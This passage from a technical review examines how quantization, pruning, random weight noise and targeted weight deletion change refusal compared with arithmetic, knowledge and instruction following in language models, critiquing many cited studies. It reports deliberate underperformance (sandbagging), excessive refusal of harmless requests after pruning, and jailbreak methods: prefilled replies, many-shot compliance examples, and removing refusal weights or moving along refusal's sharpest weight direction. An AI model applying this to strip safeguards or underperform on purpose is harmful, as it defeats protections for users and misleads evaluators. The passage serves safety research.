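Other work also finds that refusals become less consistent at higher temperatures, but the evidence for an effect on average behaviour is less clear. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B switched between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1. Yet average compliance across the four models tested was lowest at 1, possibly because more of the replies were incoherent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made Llama-based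 models more harmful on average but had no visible effect on Mistral-based ones.

When a compression study samples one reply per prompt at a high temperature, sampling variation can therefore look like damage from compression. Kadadekar avoided this by setting the temperature to zero.

### Pruning that isn't aimed at refusal

Ordinary pruning also changes refusals in both directions. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 harmful prompts before and after compression. They rounded the weights to 8 bits and to NF4, a 4-bit format, and separately used magnitude pruning to remove 10% or 20% of the weights. They kept the temperature at zero throughout.

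Li and colleagues report on how many prompts the model switched between refusing and complying, and how many of those switches were lost refusals. The rest must be new refusals.

| Model | NF4: lost / new | 10% pruned: lost / new | 20% pruned: lost / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
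| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |
| All six | 34 / 46 | 28 / 35 | 44 / 40 |

The totals don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that compression systematically degrades safeguards. With 4-bit rounding and 10% pruning, the models gained more refusals than they lost. At 20% pruning, they lost 44 and gained 40, a net loss of four in 600. The losses still matter to anyone deploying these models, because each one is a harmful request that the original model refused and the compressed one didn't. But changes in both directions look more like compression tipping close decisions than models losing the ability to refuse.

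The keyword scoring adds some uncertainty. Li and colleagues counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so a harmful answer with a warning could be counted as one. Damage that made replies ramble more could also have added such words by accident.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B also bear on Kadadekar's most extreme finding. Li and colleagues ran the original and compressed models in the same software, and the 4-bit copy refused 11 more prompts than the original. They used different prompts and a rounding method that needs no calibration data, so their results don't contradict Kadadekar's, but the results do show that rounding this model to 4 bits doesn't always destroy its refusals.

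Moderate pruning can even make a model refuse more often. Early evidence comes from *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024), which used Wanda to prune the attention layers of LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, each with seven billion weights. The models were tested on 225 harmful tasks placed inside ten *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, often through a fictional role.

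LLaMA-2 Chat refused more of these prompts at 10% and 20% sparsity, but fewer than the unpruned model at 30%. Vicuna also refused more up to 20%, while Mistral, which refused least to begin with, barely changed. These percentages refer to attention weights, and removing 20% of those removes only about 7% of the weights across all layers.

Task skill changed little over the same range, with one exception.

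| LLaMA-2 Chat | Original | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.3% | 48.1% | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K | 19.7% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Perplexity | 6.94 | 7.02 | 7.16 | 7.26 |

At 30% sparsity, the model had lost about a fifth of its arithmetic score, a drop of nearly three standard errors. By then its refusal rate had also fallen below the original model's, so these sparsity levels don't show which declined first. The fall in refusals may also partly reflect a loss of skill, because Hasan and colleagues counted an irrelevant or incorrect attempt at a harmful task as a successful jailbreak.

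Hasan and colleagues say the pruned model refuses more often because its attention is less easily distracted by the jailbreak's fictional setting. Another possibility is that pruning weakened the model's ability to follow the jailbreak's elaborate instructions. The researchers argue that the model did not lose understanding, because its scores on standard benchmarks held up, but none of those benchmarks tests whether a model can follow complicated instructions about how to behave.

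### Saying "unknown" about people

Instruction tuning also teaches models to withhold judgement when they lack information, and rounding can weaken that habit. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". For example, a passage might describe an older and a younger colleague who share an office, followed by the question of which one is bad with computers.

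In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three models 12,148 such questions at five levels of precision. They asked each question five times at a temperature of 0.3, which produced 911,100 records. They then took the questions on which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer and counted how many got that answer at least once after rounding.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 and 3 bits |
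|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5%, 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8%, 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0%, 27.5% |

Few of these changes were as slight as one stereotyped answer in five, which could easily be due to chance. Rath and Maliakkal's averages imply that, at 3 bits, models gave the stereotyped answer to the affected questions about nine times in ten.

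Rath and Maliakkal's conclusion that the models fell back on stereotypes from pretraining is less certain. Between 16 and 3 bits, the average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, while the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers, which pick the other person, must have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. Both kinds of wrong answer therefore rose by almost the same amount, as they would if the models had only become more willing to guess. These are net changes and may hide larger shifts in both directions. Questions that mostly drew stereotyped answers at 16 bits drew fewer of them at 3 bits.

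These results also don't show that withholding judgement fails before task skill. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by between 10% and 83%, so the models were damaged more generally too. At 4 bits, 2% to 6% of the unbiased answers became stereotyped, similar to the 5% of correct MMLU answers that changed in Dutta and colleagues' 4-bit test. The comparison is rough because the models and rounding methods differ, but it gives no sign that unbiased answers are especially fragile.

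*QuantiBias* (2026) reports that Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model trained from Qwen3.6-27B, declined only 2.9% of prompts that invited it to continue a stereotype, 23.2 points less than the original. Its accuracy on BBQ fell by 7.7 points, but its score on a separate measure of refusal stayed about the same. Bonsai's developers trained the model as well as reducing its precision, so the training could have caused the difference.

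## What does random noise in the weights break first?

In most of the models tested so far, random noise breaks arithmetic or programming before refusal, though in one Mistral model refusal was among the more fragile behaviours. Noise allows a cleaner comparison than compression because calibration text and file format don't affect which weights are damaged.

In the usual experiment, researchers draw a random number for every weight, and together these numbers form a direction d. They then test copies of the model at points along this direction, with weights θ + αd, where θ is the trained weights and α sets the amount of noise.

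Layers differ in the size of their weights, so some researchers first scale the direction to each layer's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖.

At α = 0.1, the noise in each layer is a tenth as large as that layer's weights. If the typical weight is 0.02 in one layer and 0.2 in another, the typical noise is 0.002 in the first and 0.02 in the second. Without this scaling, noise of 0.003 in both layers would be 15% of the typical weight in the first but only 1.5% in the second.

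### Refusal falls like a step

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues added scaled noise to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights: LLaMA-2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They gave each noisy copy the first 80 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and counted refusals by keyword. In all four models, the refusal rate hardly changed near the trained weights, then collapsed over a short distance. The paper calls the flat region a *safety basin*.

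They also tested LLaMA-2 on three MMLU subjects along a single random direction. The scores changed gradually, so they concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. The evidence for that is thin, because each subject has only 100 test questions and a score therefore has a standard error of up to five points. Chance could explain why LLaMA-2 did best on abstract algebra at α = 0.2, and slightly better on US foreign policy at α = 0.15 than with its original weights.

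The refusal test was also coarse. A model that refuses all 80 prompts could still comply with almost 4% of similar requests. The doses were about 0.05 apart, so a gradual decline over a narrower range would look like a sudden drop.

Keyword scoring can also count nonsense as compliance. Peng and colleagues found a similar basin when Llama Guard 2 judged the replies, but Llama Guard has shown the same weakness. The replies themselves are more informative, so the table describes LLaMA-2's answers to two prompts as its weights move along one random direction. The first prompt asks for a company's total spending if it invests $8,000 in one year and half as much in the next, and the second asks for a tutorial on creating and spreading viruses.

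| α | Spending question | Virus request |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| −0.25 | Correct, $12,000 | Complies |
| 0 | Correct, $12,000 | Refuses |
| 0.25 | Calls the question unclear | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |

At −0.25, the model could still do the sum but no longer refused, while at +0.25 it still refused but had trouble with the sum. The order of failure therefore depended on which way the weights moved, at least for these two prompts. The compliant reply was also partly damaged, since its first step in making a virus was to identify the needs of the people it would help. But it was fluent, and LLaMA-2's perplexity stayed low until α passed 0.4 in either direction. Refusals failed before that, so their sudden loss isn't just a collapse into nonsense.

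The system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) also affects how deep the basin is. Peng and colleagues averaged the refusal rate over the perturbed copies that had not failed completely. Removing the system prompt lowered this average from 74.1% to 20.8% for an early version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, but only from 85.3% to 80.7% for LLaMA-2. Some of Mistral's drop may come from the undamaged model refusing less often without those instructions.

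### Other behaviours have basins too

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested more behaviours and found that behaviours other than refusal also have basins. They measured what they call basic ability with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K, programming with HumanEval and refusal with AdvBench. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with eight billion weights. They added noise with the same standard deviation to every weight, without scaling it to each layer. This makes basin widths hard to compare between models, but within each model all four behaviours were tested under the same noise.

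Every behaviour had a region, called a basin, where its score barely moved, followed by a collapse. In Llama and Qwen, the basin for refusal was about as wide as the one for MMLU, while the basin for programming was narrower. In Mistral, the basin for refusal was much narrower than the one for MMLU.

The raw scores for Qwen2.5-7B show that these basins are less flat than the name suggests. HumanEval fell as follows.

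| Noise, standard deviation | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 11% | 0% |

The HumanEval score had dropped by eight points at a noise level of 0.003, which is about two standard errors on the benchmark's 164 problems. It lost most of its remaining points between 0.004 and 0.0055, falling below half its original level just after 0.005.

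In Qwen, refusal stayed at 100% up to a noise level of 0.001, while GSM8K stayed at 84% and MMLU at 76% up to 0.0015. Refusal was therefore slightly more fragile than mathematics or knowledge, if fragility is measured by the first change of any size. However, a score of 100% can only fall, so a single lost refusal was enough to count as a change. Programming was the first to collapse.

Larger models have wider basins. Chen and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found no clear basin in the half-billion-weight model. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. Peng and colleagues also found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 than in the 7-billion-weight version, so the result probably doesn't depend on how Chen and colleagues scaled the noise.

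Chen and colleagues also report narrower basins for hard tests such as GPQA than for MMLU. In three models that take both images and text, reading text in a picture had the widest basin, while visual reasoning and safety had narrower ones. They suggest that later training builds the more fragile behaviours on top of basic perception. The reading test may also have been easier, which could explain its wider basin.

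### Does pass-or-fail scoring create the basin?

A model's test score can stay flat while noise steadily weakens the behaviour being tested. Suppose a model's logit for refusing is 4 higher than its logit for complying, which makes the probability of refusal 98%. If noise cuts this margin to 2 and then to 1, the probability drops to 88% and then to 73%. But a model that always picks the option with the higher logit refuses every time until the margin reaches zero, and then it stops refusing altogether.

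How sharply the average over many prompts falls depends on how much their margins differ. If all 80 harmful requests have similar margins, the refusals fail at about the same noise level and the curve drops sharply. A test that mixes easy and hard questions probably has a wide range of margins, so its score would fall gradually even with pass-or-fail marking.

Chen and colleagues agree that the scoring method affects the result. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B by the probabilities it gave to answers, the basin disappeared and the curve became smooth. They argue that this explains their disagreement with Peng and colleagues, who they say saw a gradual decline because they scored MMLU by probabilities.

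That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because testers normally score MMLU pass-or-fail too, by checking whether the model ranks the right option first. Qwen2.5-7B also started with a higher MMLU score, 76%, while LLaMA-2 Chat scored about 48% in Hasan and colleagues' pruning tests, so LLaMA-2 probably had more answers that a small disturbance could change. Scoring LLaMA-2 both ways on the same noisy copies would separate the two explanations.

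Chen and colleagues also argue that the basin preserves the meaning of a reply even when its tokens change, and so is not only an effect of thresholds. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a strategy to hack into a government database, using the original weights and nine copies with noise of 0.01. The model always chose its most likely token, so any change in wording came from the noise. All nine copies refused, but in different words. One, for example, added an offer to explain good security practice.

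However, the five replies from the noisy copies shown in the paper all begin with the same words as the original reply, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with". The wording changed only after the model had refused. A threshold would produce this pattern if the first few tokens had wide margins and the later tokens had narrow ones. A better test would use prompts on which the noisy copies open differently but still refuse.

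The noise level in this example is also puzzling. HumanEval had fallen to zero by 0.006, so if refusals persist at 0.01, refusal is far more robust than programming. But Chen and colleagues elsewhere report a width of 0.003 for Qwen's safety basin, so the shape of their curves is more reliable than the exact widths.

### Noise from a real chip

The most direct comparison of task skill, instruction following and refusal comes from hardware research. Analog chips store each weight as an electrical conductance, which the chip can't set exactly, so every model that runs on one has noisy weights. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) applied the pattern of errors from a 64-core chip to two small models in simulation. Larger weights receive more noise, but less in proportion to their size.

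Each test was repeated with ten different draws of noise. The refusal test was XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). In the table, the share kept for MMLU is based on the score above chance, and the IFEval score counts each condition separately.

| Test | Phi-3-mini | Share kept | Llama-3.2-1B | Share kept |
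|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.9% → 58.5% | 73% | 45.8% → 22.6% | 49% |
| MMLU | 69.4% → 63.3% | 86% | 46.9% → 35.9% | 50% |
| IFEval | 62.2% → 56.6% | 91% | 60.4% → 50.0% | 83% |
| Harmful prompts refused | 82.0% → 73.3% | 89% | 77.0% → 79.1% | 103% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 18.4% → 11.4% | – | 8.0% → 11.4% | – |

Phi-3-mini lost more of its arithmetic than of any other ability, and Llama lost about half of both its arithmetic and its knowledge. Instruction following and refusal held up better in both models. Salim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pruned 3B model, which lost most of its arithmetic before it lost much instruction following.

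Noise lowered Phi-3-mini's refusal rate by 8.7 points on harmful prompts and 7.0 points on harmless ones. The gap between the two rates shrank only from 63.6 to 61.9 points, so noise seems to have made the model more likely to answer in general, with little effect on its ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. In Llama, both rates rose.

Results varied between noise draws by about 8 points either way for Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score and about 9 for Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts. An experiment with only one draw could easily find, by chance, that refusal breaks before instruction following or after it.

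Training can also change how fragile arithmetic is. Büchel and colleagues trained the models further on 20 billion tokens of the models' own text while adding noise to the weights and clipping the largest ones. With chip noise, the retrained Phi-3-mini kept 94% of its GSM8K score, while the original kept 73%. The retrained model held up better even though its activations were also rounded, which added another source of error. Without noise, it scored 76.2%, slightly lower than the original.

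Making a model robust to rounding did not make it robust to noise. SpinQuant, a method that rotates activations to make a model easier to round, produced a 4-bit copy of Phi-3-mini that still scored 74.8% on GSM8K. Adding the chip noise cut that score to 17.0%, while the copy kept just over half of its margin above chance on MMLU.

### Noise can raise a score

The rise in Llama's refusals is one of several cases where noise strengthens a behaviour. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tested models that pass their activations through the same layers several times, and added noise to the activations instead of the weights. Some refusals disappeared, but the Ouro Thinking models began to skip their reasoning and open with a refusal, which raised their refusal rate. The study also sorted replies into refusals, relevant answers, fluent but irrelevant text and broken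 text, so that nonsense was not counted as compliance.

Jailbreaks can be among the first things to stop working. Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreak prompts that other researchers had designed for LLaMA-2. Four worked on the original weights, but slightly perturbing the weights made some of those four fail. Attackers had searched for prompts that worked on one exact set of weights, so the prompts may have succeeded only by a narrow margin. Six prompts are too few to measure the effect well, but the result fits Hasan and colleagues' finding that light pruning made LLaMA-2 Chat more resistant to jailbreaks.

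Random noise can also raise task scores. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola sampled many random perturbations of large pretrained models and found that a substantial number improved performance on some task. The perturbations that helped one task most tended to harm others. They concluded that models with different skills surround the trained weights. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found that noise can also considerably improve the scores of models that deliberately underperform.

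*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) casts doubt on Gan and Isola's explanation. It left the weights unchanged and created variants of the model by adding a fixed random number to the score for each possible token. Selecting the best variants and combining their answers by vote recovered the same gains. Much of the improvement may therefore come from changing which words the model is likely to produce. Weight noise could shift refusal rates in the same way, by making an opening such as "I can't" slightly more or less likely, without affecting how the model recognises harm.

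### Average and worst directions

The curvature that Merullo and colleagues used to choose what to delete also predicts how much harm random noise does on average. Adding a small amount of noise ε to the weights changes the loss L to approximately

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀε + ½εᵀHε,

where g is the slope of the loss at the trained weights and H is again its matrix of second derivatives. Each weight's noise has mean zero, so the slope term averages to zero. The noise on different weights is independent, so the products εᵢεⱼ also average to zero unless i = j, in which case they average to the variance σ². What remains is

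E[increase in loss] ≈ ½σ² · tr(H).

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so the average harm depends on the total curvature. A step of length r in the worst direction raises the loss by ½r²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature.

A random step and a step of the same length along the sharpest direction can raise the loss by very different amounts. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in each of the other 999. The trace is 100 + 999 × 0.01 = 109.99. A random step of length 1 has, on average, a thousandth of its squared length in each direction, so it raises the loss by ½ × 109.99/1,000, or about 0.055. A step of length 1 along the sharp direction raises it by 50, about 900 times as much.

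Two behaviours can therefore fail in one order under random noise and in the opposite order under a targeted change. Suppose the curvatures above belong to refusal, while arithmetic has a curvature of 0.2 in all 1,000 directions. A random step of length 1 raises the loss for arithmetic by 0.1, nearly twice as much as for refusal. If both behaviours can tolerate the same increase, arithmetic fails first under noise. But someone who knows refusal's sharp direction can destroy refusal with a step of the same length along it, which still raises the loss for arithmetic by only 0.1.

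Behaviours also differ in how large a rise in loss they can tolerate. If a behaviour fails once its loss has risen by Δ, the formula predicts failure at noise of about √(2Δ/tr(H)). *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) derives the corresponding limit for the worst direction, a distance of √(2Δ/λ_max). A wide basin could therefore mean that the loss is flat or that the behaviour tolerates a large rise in loss.

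The formula needs a loss for each behaviour, and a refusal rate is unsuitable because it changes in jumps. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses the average divergence between the original and altered models' probabilities for replies to harmful prompts. This divergence is zero at the trained weights and can't be negative, so its slope there is also zero. The approximation still holds only for small changes. It predicts a smooth, accelerating rise in loss and can't be used to find where a basin ends.

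Chen and colleagues searched their three models directly for the most damaging direction in which to change the weights, and took steps as long as the random ones. All four behaviours collapsed at the smallest step they tried, so this experiment doesn't show which breaks first.

Later training moves the weights in directions between these extremes. *AsFT* (2025) criticises early work on safety basins for treating all directions alike, and Chen and colleagues found large differences between directions in Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the model for ten steps on harmful AdvBench examples, then moved the weights along the resulting update. Refusal collapsed quickly, while scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval held steady. Refusal also failed much sooner along a direction from training on code with hidden security flaws than along one from training on secure code, but the MMLU basin was similarly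 wide along both.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a basin under noise limits the harm from an update in any direction. If S̄ is the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of copies with noise of standard deviation σ, then moving the centre of that noise by a distance D can lower S̄ by at most D/(√(2π)·σ). With σ = 0.003, this bound reaches 1 at a distance of 0.0075, so it can't rule out a total loss of refusal beyond that distance. The noise moves Qwen's weights by about 251 and leaves the average AdvBench score above 0.9. One harmful fine-tuning update that Chen and colleagues measured had a length of 0.071, which is about 3,500 times shorter than the noise but more than nine times the 0.0075 limit.

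## What happens when a few chosen weights are removed or edited?

Random noise damages every weight, but targeted changes can have far more selective effects. Deleting a single weight can ruin a model, while deleting about one in 100,000 weights can remove most of a model's ability to write harmful answers and leave most of its other skills intact. In targeted experiments, the first behaviour to fail is usually the one the experimenters aimed at, so the side effects are more useful for working out which behaviours share weights.

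### One weight out of seven billion

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted one weight, which they call a *super weight*, from LLaMA-7B. For comparison, they kept the super weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than it. Guessing would average about 29% on the seven tests they used.

| LLaMA-7B | Average accuracy | Share kept, above chance | Perplexity |
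|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 100% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 16% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 98% | 6.08 |

The damage was worst where the model had to produce a word itself. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5% on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the missing last word of a passage, and from 94.6% to 39.4% on SciQ, where it chooses from four answers.

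The super weight sits in an early feed-forward layer, where it multiplies an already large input. This produces an enormous activation that later layers carry forward at the same size, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks this activation by 75% and makes the model more likely to produce filler words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Zhou and colleagues' 2-bit models also mostly produced words like "the", so extreme rounding may disturb the same activation, though neither team tested this.

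Yu and colleagues then restored the large activation but not the weight, and reported that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery was 31%.

Most of the models examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. Instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B had super weights in the same places as the base models, so these weights seem to form during pretraining.

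Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleted the listed super weights in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In five other models they chose weights by size alone, and deleting those had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but the evidence is weak because a super weight need not be among the very largest weights. Yu's team located super weights by looking for spikes in the activations.

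The replication also shows that multiple-choice tests can be misleading. Removing OLMo-7B's super weights raised its perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, yet the model kept about three-quarters of its margin above chance on ARC-Easy.

Changing large weights can be as harmful as deleting them. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its ARC-Easy score fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised the score from 60.7% to 64.2%.

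Some models also depend heavily on a few larger components. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of experts seriously harms performance, especially in mathematical reasoning.

### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

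Super weights support nearly everything a model does. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues instead looked for weights that support one behaviour, which is writing a useful answer to a harmful request after an attacker has got past the model's refusals. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights.

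They scored each weight w by its effect on the model's loss L for harmful answers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer. The score is

I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w,

averaged over 412 examples. Deleting w changes it by −w, so the loss changes by approximately −I(w). Suppose a weight of 0.02 has a gradient of −0.5. Its score is −0.01, so deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.01 and make the harmful answer slightly less likely. Salim and colleagues used the same product but dropped its sign, which is enough to find important weights but doesn't show whether a weight makes an answer more or less likely.

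Many of the selected weights could also be important for ordinary tasks. Orgad and colleagues therefore scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and spared those that ranked highly. If S_harm is the set of weights that contribute most to harmful answers and S_general the set that matters most for ordinary ones, they deleted

S = S_harm − S_general,

the weights in the first set but not the second. This came to between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the Llama model.

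The next table gives the results for two of the models. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored harmful answers from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a full and specific answer, so nonsense didn't count as compliance. In the tests of harmful answers, recognition and explanation, the researchers wrote the start of each of the model's replies to get around refusals.

| Ability | Llama 8B, before → after | Qwen 14B, before → after |
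|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 0 to 1 | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests recognised as harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Explanations of harm, 1 to 5 | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |

Harmful answers nearly disappeared after pruning, while factual recall fell by only four points. The pruned models could still recognise and explain harm, though less well than before. Llama failed to identify almost a third of harmless requests as harmless. When scores are averaged across harmful and harmless requests and corrected for guessing, Llama kept about 70% of its ability to tell them apart, and Qwen kept about 79%.

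Among the general skills, instruction following suffered most. Orgad and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, and a separate test on harmless questions about money supports that explanation. Llama refused 70.1% of these questions after pruning, up from 2.3%. The 14B Qwen model still gave a full answer to 93.3% of them, but it apologised in 73.0% of its replies. Excessive caution may therefore account for part of the apparent loss of skill.

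Pruning reduced harmful generation less under stronger attacks. Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35 on requests that weren't used to find the weights, with refusals disabled and the reply already begun. Under the same conditions, the pruned 14B Qwen model scored 0.13 and the 32B model 0.46. Pruning gave Llama no protection when the prompt contained 16 invented examples of an assistant complying. The pruned model scored 0.25 and the original 0.22.

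Training the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples restored much of the ability. Some of the new answers looked like harmful advice but contained nothing usable. Recovery from so little training suggests that pruning had blocked the use of the knowledge without erasing it.

### Does the effect depend on which weights are removed?

To check that the choice of weights mattered, Orgad and colleagues also deleted random weights that matched the chosen set in number, size and location within the model. Harmful answers and general skills stayed at their original levels. Deleting the next-ranked weights from the harmful-answer list reduced harmful answers, but less than deleting the top-ranked ones, so the chosen set has no sharp boundary.

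The same weights contributed to several kinds of harmful output. For example, deleting weights selected using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

Another control tested whether this method can isolate any ability it is applied to. The researchers used TriviaQA questions to select weights for factual recall instead. In all three models, harmful answers fell roughly linearly as recall fell. They conclude that factual knowledge isn't separable the way harmful generation is. But a specific harmful answer needs facts, so we would expect it to get worse as facts disappear, even if the two abilities used separate weights. A stronger control would measure something that needs few facts, such as arithmetic. Jin and colleagues' pruning and Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit both reduced recall more than the ability to use facts given in the prompt,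 so factual recall can be separated from at least some skills.

Orgad and colleagues then removed weights that support refusal. Llama's refusal rate fell from 85% to about 10% or less, but it could still write harmful answers. Pruning can therefore remove either refusal or the ability to write harmful answers while leaving the other. This double dissociation is better evidence for separate mechanisms than if pruning could remove only one of them.

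Refusal was harder to separate from understanding harm. After the smaller of two cuts aimed at refusal, the score for Llama's explanations of harm dropped from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 5. After the larger cut, the 14B Qwen model wrote fluent but absurd explanations. For example, when asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, it wrote that the harm came from the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software".

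The team also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Deleting a small set of weights before this training reduced the general misbehaviour, but the model still learned the narrow behaviour. Deleting the weights for harmful answers had much less effect, so the researchers regard harmful answers and emergent misalignment as distinct problems.

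The researchers claim only that the chosen weights are necessary for much of the model's harmful output. Those weights aren't sufficient to produce it, because the model collapses when all the others are deleted.

### Separation grows during training

OLMo-3 7B is useful for studying when this separation appears because its developers released copies from successive stages of training. Orgad and colleagues pruned each copy and recorded how much they could reduce harmful answers without lowering its TriviaQA score by more than five points. They wrote the start of each reply for the model, and repeated the test on the last three copies with refusals disabled.

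| Copy taken after | Reduction in harmful answers | With refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37% | – |
| Mid-training | 46% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After supervised fine-tuning (the usual form of instruction tuning), pruning reduced harmful answers mostly by making the model refuse more. When refusals were disabled, the reduction was less than half as large. Preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, was the first stage after which pruning greatly reduced harmful answers even without refusals.

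Orgad and colleagues suggest that alignment training gathers the weights needed for harmful answers into a smaller and more separate set. The comparison can't show that safety training is the cause, because each later copy had also had more training of other kinds. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, gives their view some support, since the reduction was only 12% with refusals disabled. The separation also depended on model size, with none in the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and the clearest in the 14B and 32B versions.

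### Is there a separate safety region?

According to Orgad and colleagues, two 2024 studies found that refusal depends on a small part of a model: Wei and colleagues showed that fewer than 3% of weights contribute to safety alignment, and Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. Orgad's team also found that refusal is concentrated in certain layers. Removing refusal weights from five to seven neighbouring layers, at most a sixth of the model, had as much effect as removing them from every layer. Harmful generation was more spread out. Pruning half of Llama's layers could match the full effect, but pruning half the layers was never enough in either Qwen model.

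Ponkshe and colleagues (2026) looked for linear subspaces of the weights that held safety behaviour, and found none that were cleanly separable. A subspace is a set of directions, each of which can combine many weights. Their result is compatible with that of Orgad and colleagues, who selected individual weights and whose clearest result concerns the ability to write harmful answers. A model could depend on a compact set of weights to write harmful answers without having a subspace that contains all of its safety training and nothing else.

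In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed about 3% of the weights in Mistral-7B-Instruct, choosing those that were more active in unsafe replies than in safe ones. This was at least 3,000 times the share that Orgad's team removed from its models, and the side effects were worse. Unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless requests doubled from 22.7% to 46.0%, and a rating of general usefulness fell from 8.1 to 7.1 out of 10.

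Si and colleagues report that the pruned model could still recognise unsafe requests and had become more likely to refuse them. This is consistent with Orgad's results for a later version of the same Mistral model, in which pruning had little effect once refusals were removed. The lower rate of unsafe replies may be due more to extra refusals than to a lost ability to produce such replies.

### How an editor rewrites a fact

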